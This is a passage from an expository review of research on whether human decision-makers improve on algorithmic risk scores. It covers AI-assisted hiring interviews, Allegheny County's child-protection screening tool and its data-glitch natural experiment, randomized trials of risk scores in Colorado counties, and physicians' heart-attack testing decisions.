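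A recruiter who conducts an interview herself may notice things that a recording doesn't capture. In this experiment, having an AI conduct the interview instead did no visible harm. The AI covered slightly more of the required topics, and its interviews varied less, which Jabarian and Henkel think removed some of the noise in what recruiters learned. After an AI interview, recruiters also gave more weight to the language test and less to the interview score.

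The AI did not recommend whom to hire, so the recruiters had no recommendations to override, and the experiment can't show whether their judgment improved on an algorithm's. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI interviewer's ratings help recruiters. In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only résumés and a résumé score, while others also saw the AI's report on each applicant's skills. Hiring managers who knew nothing about the experiment then interviewed the applicants each group had shortlisted. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The difference has a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be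 close to zero or above 30 points. A second experiment with 34,493 applications found a similar difference of 20 points, with a standard error of 11.8.

These experiments suggest that the AI's report gave recruiters useful information they didn't already have. They don't show that the recruiters added anything to the report, because they compared recruiters who had the report with recruiters who didn't, not with a shortlist based on the AI's scores alone. The final outcome is a manager's opinion after an interview, not job performance. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the system.

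*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judgments of the same interviews. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology jobs in the United States for about two months from April 2024. Applicants recorded answers to set questions, and professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the recordings separately. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' careers 12 months later, measured by whether they had found a job, whether they were employed and how senior they were.

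The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day. An applicant's first answer also tended to influence how recruiters scored the rest, and they bunched their scores together, which made it harder to tell strong applicants from weak ones. Some of these errors might disappear if recruiters saw the AI's scores. In earlier field experiments, Avery and coauthors found that showing evaluators such scores closed a gender gap in their assessments that had disadvantaged women.

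The recruiters in Avery and colleagues' study judged the applicants independently of the AI, so the study does not measure what would have happened if they had overridden it. Their lower accuracy than the AI's doesn't rule out private information, but they worked from the same recordings as the AI, so they had little chance to learn anything about the applicants that was unavailable to it.

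## Call screeners and risk scores in Allegheny County

Unlike recruiters who score a recorded interview, a call screener in Allegheny County has information that the algorithm lacks, because she has talked to the caller. An average call takes her 25 to 35 minutes, including the time she spends writing a report for her supervisor (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). The county has given several groups of researchers its records of the scores and the screeners' decisions, so we know a fair amount about what screeners did when they had both a score and a phone call.

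### The score and its default decisions

The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports that the county received between 2010 and 2014, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. One of its two models estimated the chance that someone would report the child again, and the other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care. The screener saw one number from 1 to 20, the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. Later versions dropped the model that predicted new reports because a family could get a high score for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect. The score now estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years.

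The county replaced the model in November 2018 and introduced a third version in July 2019. The third version was still the latest in April 2024, according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024). On its web page, the county describes the tool as in use but doesn't name a version. It also describes the score as the likelihood of harm, although a child can be harmed without the case reaching a judge.

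When a score is very high or very low, the software preselects a decision. Under rules the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in 2024, a score of 18 or more triggers the high-risk protocol if any child in the household is under 16, and the default is to screen in. A score of 12 or less triggers the low-risk protocol if every child is at least seven, and the default is to screen out. In both cases, the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of a number. Supervisors can override either default, but only closing a high-risk report requires their explicit approval. For all other reports, the screener sees the number and the software sets no default. The investigators who later visit the family never see the score.

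Staff often override the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that in 2016 and 2017, staff screened in only 66% of the reports that the tool had labeled mandatory. Compliance seems to have risen since then. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) reports that, in data beginning in late October 2019, staff screened in 82% of high-risk cases and 19% of low-risk ones, so they departed from the default for each group a little less than a fifth of the time.

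### What the call adds

The screener could look up everything that goes into the score herself. Before 2016, the county expected screeners to review the same records, but it gave them little guidance on how to weigh hundreds of facts about a family and had no way to check whether they had reviewed them. The tool's main advantage is therefore in processing the records, while the screener also has information from the call that the score leaves out. If the family of the boy with the burned palm has few records, his score may be low, but the empty house and the untreated burn are reasons to override it.

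According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners used details of the allegation to work out a causal story about each family, which helped them decide whether to rely on the score. The department also summarizes a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which screeners rated each case from 1 to 3 on both risk and the severity of the threat to the child. Their decisions followed the product of these two ratings more closely than they followed the score. The screeners were using something besides the score, but this doesn't show whether it predicted anything.

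According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners also don't learn what happened to the families they screened in or out, except in rare cases where a child died or nearly died. A screener could spend years treating a caller's hesitation as a warning sign without learning whether it was one. Those rare cases may not be a good guide either, if screeners react to them as the low-skill bail judges reacted to shocking crimes.

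### A glitch as a natural experiment

Until February 2019, faulty database queries sometimes replaced correct information about a family with zeros. A family with five earlier reports could appear to have none, and a score that should have been 18 might appear as 12. The screeners didn't know about the error, but they could still open the correct records. The county later recalculated the scores and gave researchers both versions.

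De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident to study whether screeners follow a score blindly. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, screeners screened in almost 60% of those whose scores were too low (for example, a 12 that should have been an 18) and about 30% of the others. If screeners had looked only at the displayed score, the two rates would have been similar. Of the reports screened in, investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. The tool's data cover August 2016 to December 2017.

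Screeners also caught large errors. When the corrected score should have triggered a mandatory label, they screened in reports at about the same rate whether the displayed placement score was right or more than 12 points too low. They were less successful with scores that were too high, and outside the top range of scores they treated overestimates much like correct scores.

These results are good evidence that screeners didn't follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they used private information. The facts the glitch erased were observable, since a screener could find the five earlier reports by opening the family's file. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to these files and experience working without a score helped screeners notice when something was wrong. Some may have reached the right decision from the call alone, but the data don't separate the two explanations.

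In a later version of the study, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they could partly predict the size of the error from the family's records. A query can wrongly return zero only for a family that has something on file, so the glitch was not random either. They therefore compared reports with the same corrected score, allowing for the screener, the month and the type of allegation. The odds of being screened in were about 1.7 times as high for underestimated reports as for correctly scored ones, whereas they would have been equal if screeners had exactly undone the errors. Once staff had investigated, the odds of opening or reopening a case were about 2.8 times as high. The underestimated families therefore seem to have been riskier than even their corrected scores implied.

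Private information could explain this, since screeners may have heard about the extra risk on the phone. But they may also have found it in parts of the file that the model weighted badly. The later version does contain a warning about defaults. In the 41 reports where the glitch mistakenly produced a mandatory label, screeners seemed more likely to order an investigation, and investigators seemed less likely to find a reason to act. With so few reports, both differences could be due to chance.

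Most of the errors were also mild. Among reports that should have had a mandatory label, the displayed score was off by more than five points in only 10%. A screener who saw a 16 instead of an 18 still had a strong hint that the family was high-risk.

### Experienced and newer screeners

Many of the screeners in the glitch study had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who started later would be as good at spotting mistakes. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with reports from December 2016 to December 2019. Reports up to July 2018 had both the displayed and the corrected scores. Screeners counted as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. Those who started after it arrived counted as junior if they had handled at least 300.

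The study found no evidence that senior screeners were better at compensating for the glitch. Junior screeners could open the same files, so this result fits the view that access to the records mattered more than experience.

Overall, senior screeners screened in far more reports than junior screeners did when the displayed scores were the same and the facts were similar, and their decisions matched the score less closely. Junior screeners may have used the score better, or they may have had less judgment of their own to weigh against it. Cheng and Chouldechova lean toward the second explanation and advise agencies with high turnover to find ways to preserve what experienced staff know. But the senior screeners' extra investigations would be evidence of knowledge only if they went disproportionately to the children who needed them, because a screener who was simply more cautious would also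 depart from the score more often.

### Racial gaps with and without discretion

About half of the reports that screeners can close involve a Black child, although about 13% of the county's residents are Black. Researchers have concluded both that the tool reduced racial gaps in screening and that screeners reduced the gaps the tool would have produced.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) argue for the second in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They compared screeners' decisions with those that would have followed from the score alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a similar comparison in the later version of the glitch study. Between August 2016 and December 2017, screeners sent 62% of reports involving a Black child for investigation and 53% of other reports. If the county had instead investigated the same number of reports, choosing those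 with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%. Screeners' discretion therefore reduced the gap from 15 percentage points to 9.

Random overrides would also have shrunk the gap, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the screeners had private information. Suppose the score had decided 60% of the reports, and screeners had decided the other 40% by a lottery with a 57% chance of investigation, the overall rate. They would have screened in about 62% of reports involving a Black child and 53% of the others, the same as the real figures. The glitch results show that the screeners weren't choosing at random. But to credit their private information with the smaller gap, we would also need to know that their overrides were accurate. The scores displayed in this comparison also contained the glitch, so a working tool might have produced a different gap.

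Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compare screeners' decisions with the tool to decisions under the earlier system, when screeners had no score. In nearly 80,000 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, they found that the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white families fell by 3.3 percentage points from 10.9, a reduction of 31%. Among families with the same score, the gap fell by 3.1 points from 6.4.

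Most of the change came from the highest scores, where the county's defaults leave screeners the least discretion. Before the tool, screeners investigated high-scoring Black families more often than white families with equally high scores. A default to screen in gives screeners less chance to treat the two groups differently, and the gap among high-scoring families fell by 6 points, or 65%. The county's summary reports a larger reduction of 83%, from a 2023 draft of the same study.

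Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at children whom courts removed from home within three months. Their control group was abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. Relative to those reports, the racial gap in removals fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, but this estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this, and the county did not commission the study.

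Stanford University researchers evaluated the tool twice for the county. The first evaluation, from 2019, followed the original tool for 17 months. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, that evaluation had little power to detect effects but suggested that decisions to investigate had become more accurate, especially for white children. For the second, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared January 2015 to July 2016 with a period that began in late October 2019, using data through March 2021. They concluded that the tool and the policy changes around it had modestly improved several outcomes and modestly narrowed racial differences.

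In the second evaluation, whether the gap in screen-in rates narrowed or widened depends on what the researchers held constant. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that it narrowed from 5.0 percentage points to 3.4 after they adjusted for risk score, age and other characteristics, but widened from 6.7 points to 13.5 without those adjustments.

| Study | Comparison | Data | Gap in screen-in rates, in percentage points |
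|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, later version | Score alone against screeners with the score | August 2016 to December 2017 | 15 against 9 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, later version | Before and after the tool | January 2015 to December 2017 | 9 before, 9 after |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Before and after the tool, unadjusted | January 2010 to September 2019 | 10.9 before, 7.6 after |
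| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Before and after the tool, unadjusted | January 2015 to July 2016, and from October 2019 | 6.7 before, 13.5 after |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | The same, adjusted for risk score and other factors | The same | 5.0 before, 3.4 after |

Adjusting for the score shows whether staff treat families with the same score alike, but it leaves out any gap that comes from the score itself. If Black families have higher scores because public agencies have recorded more about them, staff who followed the score perfectly would have no adjusted gap but could still have a large unadjusted one. But part of the increase to 13.5 points may have other causes. Families in the later period had higher scores overall, and the county had changed how it handled reports about families with open cases. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince included those reports, while Rittenhouse and colleagues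 left them out.

The results also depend on the years compared. Rittenhouse and colleagues' annual estimates show that the overall gap shrank in 2016 and then grew again, but the reduction among high-risk families lasted. The second Stanford evaluation leaves three years between its two periods, and the COVID-19 pandemic began during the later one. Unlike in Colorado, where researchers assigned a similar score at random, nobody randomly assigned the tool in Allegheny County.

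The two headline conclusions can both be true. The score alone would have produced the largest gap, screeners alone produced a smaller one, and screeners with the score may have produced the smallest. If so, screeners and the score together did better on this one measure than either alone. But the glitch study found no change from before the tool was introduced, and a small gap has limited value if the wrong children in both groups get investigated.

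### When the agency makes the outcome

We need an outcome to judge whether an override was correct. The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which happens only if someone makes a report, a screener sends out an investigator, the investigator finds the child unsafe and a court agrees. The screener and the investigator, who make two of these decisions, work for the agency being studied.

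Judging a screener's decision by whether the child is later removed from home can give the wrong answer. Suppose she overrides a low score and sends a caseworker to visit the boy with the burned palm. The caseworker arranges after-school care, the boy is never alone with the stove again, and no court hears about him. Because he wasn't removed, the investigation counts as unnecessary. If she instead closes the report, and the boy burns himself twice more but nobody calls, her decision counts as correct because he still wasn't removed.

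Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge the first problem. They count a report as a false positive if staff investigated it and no child entered foster care within six months, and as a false negative if staff closed it and a child entered foster care in that time. After the county adopted the tool, false positives fell by about 4% for both Black and white families. False negatives fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports for Black families and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families. Among high-risk families, false positives rose, as expected when the default is to investigate. The researchers point out that some of those investigations may have helped families enough to make foster care unnecessary.

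In Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures, how well staff chose when to override the high-risk default depends on the outcome measured. Within 180 days, courts removed 9.3% of the high-risk children whom staff had screened in during the later period, compared with 2.8% of the 928 whom staff had screened out, so staff seem to have known which families were safer. But 40% of the first group and 36% of the second were reported again in that time, which suggests that staff could hardly tell who would be the subject of a new report.

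Both comparisons are imperfect because an investigation can affect the outcomes being compared. A caseworker who visits a home may find grounds for removal that nobody would otherwise have seen, and an investigation can also lead to new reports or prevent them. Before the tool was introduced, courts had removed 7.1% of the high-risk children whom staff screened out, so the later overrides may have been better chosen. However, removals also fell among the high-risk children whom staff investigated, from 12.4% to 9.3%.

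Administrative rules can change an outcome without any change in how children are treated at home. Before March 2019, an investigation that reached its 60th day automatically became an open case. The rule was then reversed, so that reaching the 60th day automatically meant no case was opened. The share of investigations that led to services fell noticeably, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had to exclude investigations that lasted 60 days or more. The glitch study's data come from before the change, so some of the cases that seemed to confirm a screener's override may have been open only because the investigation reached its 60th day.

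The same difficulty affects the argument for the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that before 2016, screeners investigated almost half of the cases that the tool would have scored as lowest-risk and closed one in four of those it would have scored as highest-risk. Some of those decisions were surely mistakes, but others may have been based on what the caller said, and comparing them with the score counts them all as mistakes.

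Racial comparisons have the same weakness. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince note that nobody knows the true rates of maltreatment among Black and white children. A narrower gap in investigations could therefore move the county either closer to treating equally endangered children alike or further from it.

### Objections and the county's replies

Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held seven discussion groups on such tools with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, most reactions were negative. Participants said the tools extend surveillance of families and perpetuate racism. Some thought the money should go to families instead and affected families should have more say.

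The department replies that many of these concerns did not seem justified. It notes that the participants had not seen the evidence of smaller racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about child welfare in general. It also emphasizes that staff keep their discretion. Allegheny County cites an independent ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than what came before.

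Evidence of smaller racial gaps doesn't address the objection about surveillance. A family that relies on public services leaves more records than one that pays for private help, and the model can use only what is on record. In the glitch study, De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate that the county would have investigated 65% of reports from poorer neighborhoods and 54% of the others if the displayed score alone had determined decisions in 2016 and 2017. With screeners deciding, the rates were 58% and 57%. The objection therefore seems right about the score, but the county has a point that people make the decisions. As with race, though, noise could account for part of the difference.

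According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the score and were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also felt that the county gave little weight to their feedback. Despite a three-hour training session when the county introduced the tool, they didn't know which facts it used or how it weighted them, which makes double counting harder to avoid.

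In 2024, the department said it would train new screeners in how the model works and might show them several scores for different outcomes instead of one. It also plans to tell screeners when their overrides tend to improve or weaken performance, which could help them learn which details of a call are informative. However, if the department judges performance by whether children are later removed, an override that got a family help in time to prevent a removal would be counted as a mistake.

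## Trials of risk scores in other child-protection agencies

In Allegheny County, the agency's own decisions help determine whether a court removes a child from home, so removals are a poor test of those decisions. Grimon and Mills used hospital records instead, because an agency doesn't decide whether a child arrives at an emergency room with a broken arm.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

The trial covered 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers reviewed new reports. After someone read the allegation aloud, the supervisor usually looked up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's chance of being removed from home within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The team then talked until everyone agreed on whether to investigate.

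The score was based mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection, which workers could look up themselves, and it left out the current allegation. Observable and private information were therefore unusually easy to separate.

The software showed the score only for households chosen at random, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Workers didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

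Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report so that checkups prompted by an investigation wouldn't distort the results. They put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them to form a harm index. The February 2026 version of the study gives these results:

| Outcome | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
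|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| High-priority visits per 100 children | 54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per 100 children | 14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Visits related to substance exposure per 100 children | 8 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Intentional injuries per 100 children | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per 100 children | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

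Every estimate points toward less harm, but only the effect on the index is statistically significant at the 5% level, and barely so. Given the standard error, the effect on injury admissions could plausibly be anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An earlier draft reported a 29% fall. Grimon and Mills registered the six hospital outcomes in advance, but not how they combined them. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results, although the effect on a simple count of distinct visits had a p-value of 0.10.

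Much of the improvement was among the children who came to the most harm. Without the score, 1.5% of children ended up in the worst 1% of the whole sample on the harm index, and access to the score reduced that share by about 60%. This is statistically the strongest result (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. It also concerns fewer than 50 children, some of whom had index values more than 20 standard deviations above the average.

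Access to the score had no significant effect on total hospital visits, which suggests that the fall in harm was not caused by families avoiding hospitals to escape attention. Grimon and Mills also looked at families whose score should have been available but temporarily wasn't. Children in these families did no better than the control group, as one would expect if seeing the score was what helped.

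### Different families, not more investigations

Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the score. The chance of an investigation was nearly the same at every score, and access to the tool barely changed that. This is less surprising given that state law makes the current allegation decisive in many cases, and that 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year.

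Seeing the score changed which children teams chose to investigate at a given level of risk. Among children whom teams did not investigate after the first report, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score. Because random assignment made the two groups of families alike and neither group of children was investigated, the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognizing which children were safe. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

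Investigators, who never saw the score, also found injuries on about 11% of the children sent to them by teams with the score, compared with 6% for teams without it. Hospital records from before the report, which the teams couldn't see, show a similar pattern. Among children with scores of 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to investigate those with less past harm, but teams with the score did not.

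Better selection can explain the whole fall in harm only if investigations work very well. If the 70% of children left alone were safer by 0.06 standard deviations on average, the other 30% must have been in greater danger by about 0.14. For overall harm to fall by 0.05, investigations would have had to prevent all of that extra harm and slightly more. This is possible, but the estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be much smaller.

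### Racial and other disparities

Without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm on average than other children. Grimon and Mills estimate that access to the score cut these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers now attribute to their misuse of a statistical command. They also calculate that someone who initially thought the score might do anything from tripling a gap to reversing it could, after seeing the data, mostly rule out a wider gap by ethnicity, sex or income, but not by race.

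The evidence on race is thin because only 170 of the children were Black. Teams without the score investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. Access to the score reduced the rate for Black children by an estimated 13 points, mainly among those with low scores, but this figure is also imprecise. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. They found no sign that the children who escaped investigation came to more harm, but with so few children they could have missed an increase.

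### What the teams talked about

Grimon and Mills think the score helped by making family history easier to take in. A worker who doesn't have to add up 15 old reports in her head can think more about what the caller said and whether it marks a change. If so, the score helped the team make better use of private information that the score itself didn't contain.

To test this, the researchers used a language model to sort the notes teams wrote during their discussions of about 11,000 reports into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics whether a team had access to the score. Given one case with access and one without, they could tell which was which about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the discussions changed only slightly.

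They then counted words. With the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.059). The share with words about time, such as "new", "current" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 points (p = 0.039). This fits the proposed mechanism, but the list of time words also includes "prior", "past" and "history". A team that talked more about old reports would also use more of these words, so the counts can't show that attention moved to the current allegation.

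A second piece of evidence is that the benefits were almost entirely in hard cases, where workers would gain most from having less to keep track of. Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations when the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", and by about the same amount when the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. In the other cases, the fall was close to zero. However, discussions did not get noticeably shorter, so if the score saved time on family history, the teams used that time for something else.

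Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the number itself may not have mattered. Seeing any score may have reminded workers to take the family's history seriously, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of the information in the score.

### Could the score have done better alone?

The trial shows that workers did better with the score than without it. Complementarity also requires them to do better than the score alone, which the trial didn't test because it had no group of families with decisions based only on the score. Such a group would have been illegal, because the county must investigate an allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and a score of 1. A complaint about a child with a score of 20 may also fail to meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

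Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They started with the control group, where teams had no score, and sorted the children into four cells:

| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the harm that occurred | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
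| Team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred |

The assumptions favor the score because they credit it for every child it would have added without penalizing it for any child it would have dropped. Nobody knows how much an investigation helps, so the researchers tried a range of benefits. They assumed the same benefit for every child, except that harm could not fall below zero hospital visits. Estimated harm was lower when workers used the score than when the score decided alone, unless an investigation reduced harm by more than about one standard deviation. That would be a very large benefit, since the gap in harm between children who entered foster care and those who didn't was only about half as large.

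However, the difference between workers with the score and the score alone was not statistically significant. The trial gives moderately good evidence that the score improved on human judgment. It gives weaker evidence that human judgment improved on the score, which is the claim that depends on private information.

The second exercise tests whether workers should have followed the score a little more, for example under a rule that they must investigate the highest scores, like Allegheny County's default. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule might have helped them. But when teams could see the score, the equivalent figure was only 0.1, so a mandatory rule would have prevented little further harm.

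This comparison assumes that the children with the most later harm are the ones an investigation would help most. It also depends on a small group, and the improvement has a p-value of 0.07. Still, we would expect this improvement if workers had good reasons for overriding a score of 20, and it is closer to direct evidence of private information than the first exercise is.

The researchers also compared who would have been investigated, which requires no assumption about the effects of investigations. Following the score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than teams without the score did. Workers who had the score kept those gaps smaller. As in Allegheny County, random overrides could also shrink a gap, but they would not explain the hospital results.

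### Small changes elsewhere

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. The county introduced the tool in December 2021, but because of a technical problem, only the teams that met in the morning could see the score. The data run from October 2020 to September 2023 and include about 130,000 observations, each for a child named in a report.

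According to Haim and Vaithianathan, morning teams with the score investigated somewhat fewer low-risk children, and the effect faded over time even as more teams consulted the tool. They found no similar effect on high-risk reports. In the simplest comparison, access to the score lowered the investigation rate by 3.6 percentage points. With all controls included, the estimate for the lowest-risk children was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

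The study is much weaker than its size suggests. Its methods section describes comparing the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this design impossible. The main estimates use between 6,845 and 22,804 observations. The teams also saw different kinds of reports, with more from relatives in the morning and more from medical staff in the afternoon. Some results conflict. One table shows fewer new reports within two years when teams used the score, and another shows more.

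Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied how teams use a score by transcribing 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, from soon after the county introduced its tool. The meetings covered 207 reports, only some of which had a score. Workers changed their decision because of a high score in two cases. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to ask colleagues already assigned to the family to look into a new allegation of sexual abuse.

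When the score matched their decision, workers welcomed it and moved on. They found scores in the middle useless, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When the score did not match their decision, they explained why it was wrong. For example, a family with a score of 19 had old problems that the agency had already investigated, and another family was already working with a social worker. Workers also considered who the caller was, trusting nurses and police officers more than adults going through a divorce.

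These are good examples of private information, but Eiermann and colleagues had no outcome data to show whether the workers were right. If workers accept every score that agrees with them and find a flaw in every score that doesn't, they will keep their mistakes along with their knowledge. Some of the explanations were also wrong about the tool. Workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model didn't use criminal records. A worker who makes this mistake may ignore a fact because she thinks the score already includes it, and then the fact isn't counted at all.

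The meetings were part of a larger randomized trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, published in the *Journal of Human Resources* in 2025. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills add that these teams' discussions were slightly shorter, but that the trial was too small, partly because of the pandemic, to detect effects on what later happened to the children.

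The design also made such effects hard to detect. The trial assigned the score to teams on particular days, so a family could get a new assignment with each report. If half of all meetings had the score, seven in eight families with three reports would have had it at least once, leaving few that never had it for comparison. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by assigning the score to households instead.

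### Why the results differ

The studies' findings conflict less than they appear to. In Douglas County, decisions had no detectable relationship to the scores, and Eiermann and colleagues inferred from this that the tool had little influence. But decisions were also nearly unrelated to scores in Grimon and Mills's trial, where children seem to have benefited. A researcher who checks only whether workers' decisions move toward the score will miss any benefit that comes from workers making better use of the allegation.

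The timing of the score may also matter. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, the team saw the score before deliberating. In Douglas County, workers read the history and the report, reached an initial decision, and then looked at the score. By then the score couldn't save them the work of reading the history, and they already had a decision to defend. None of these studies varied the order, so this explanation remains untested.

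Chance is probably also part of the answer. When a true effect is modest and the data are noisy, studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate it. Grimon and Mills's main result has a p-value of 0.046, so a second trial of the same tool would probably find a smaller benefit. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (2024), Eiermann examined 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting such tools at the investigation stage reduced confirmed maltreatment by only about 1%.

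A newer trial had more encouraging results, though it tested a score at a later stage. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomized access to a score for 4,752 children's cases over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which investigations need closer scrutiny. With the score, the children at highest predicted risk got more services and foster-care placements, and there were fewer new reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Because the benefit came as more services and placements went to children with high scores, it may be due more to the model's predictions from the records than to supervisors' private information.

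The people who build these tools have been closely involved in studying them. Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand developed the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial and supplied its scores and the record of each family's assignment in the trial. She and Emily Putnam-Hornstein lead the research program that includes the trial, and both are co-authors of Rittenhouse and colleagues' study of Allegheny County. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon teams. Eiermann and colleagues had no part in developing the Douglas County tool, which the same center built.

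Developers' interest in favorable results doesn't explain the pattern well, since Haim and Vaithianathan reported disappointing ones. Grimon and Mills also registered their hospital outcomes in advance and obtained the records from the state's hospital association, so the developers had little opportunity to influence the main measure.

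## Physicians' decisions to test, admit and treat

A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency room with nausea and a mild squeezing in his chest. His records show diabetes and years of worrying blood tests, so a model that uses only those records might predict a high risk of a heart attack. The physician also sees that his color is good. He tells her the squeezing started after a huge meal and stopped when he took an antacid. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, looks normal. She sends him home without further tests.

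The physician may have been right not to test the patient, because what she saw and heard may put his risk well below what the records suggest. With a different patient, she might skip the test because he is too frail for the treatment that would follow. Or she may have missed a heart attack in the first patient, since one can feel a lot like acid reflux. Without a test result, a researcher can't tell directly which it was. But the problem of selective labels is less severe here than in bail decisions, because an untested patient can still have a heart attack, and hospital and death records may show it.

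### Who gets tested for a heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used such records to judge physicians' decisions in 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. A journal published the study in 2022, but the figures here are from the August 2021 revision unless otherwise stated.

A heart attack here means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. A physician can check for one by ordering a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise, or catheterization, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into the arteries and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. The cardiologist can then open the blockage with a small metal tube called a stent. Catheterization costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause a stroke or kidney failure. Physicians ordered one of these tests in about 3%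 of visits, and about 15% of the patients they tested got treatment for a blockage.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on three quarters of the patients to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, and reported results for the rest. The model used 16,405 variables, including two years of diagnoses, procedures, lab results and vital signs, as well as the main symptom recorded at the triage desk. It did not use information gathered after triage, such as the results of the physical examination or the ECG. The physicians never saw its predictions, so they weren't overriding it.

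Among tested patients, the model distinguished high risk from low risk well. In the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the tenth with the highest. Testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved in the lowest-risk fifth and about $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. If the hospital paid for tests only up to a commonly used limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, it would drop 62% of them.

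Private information is not a good defense of those low-value tests. If physicians had known something that made these patients riskier than their records suggested, the tests would have found more blockages.

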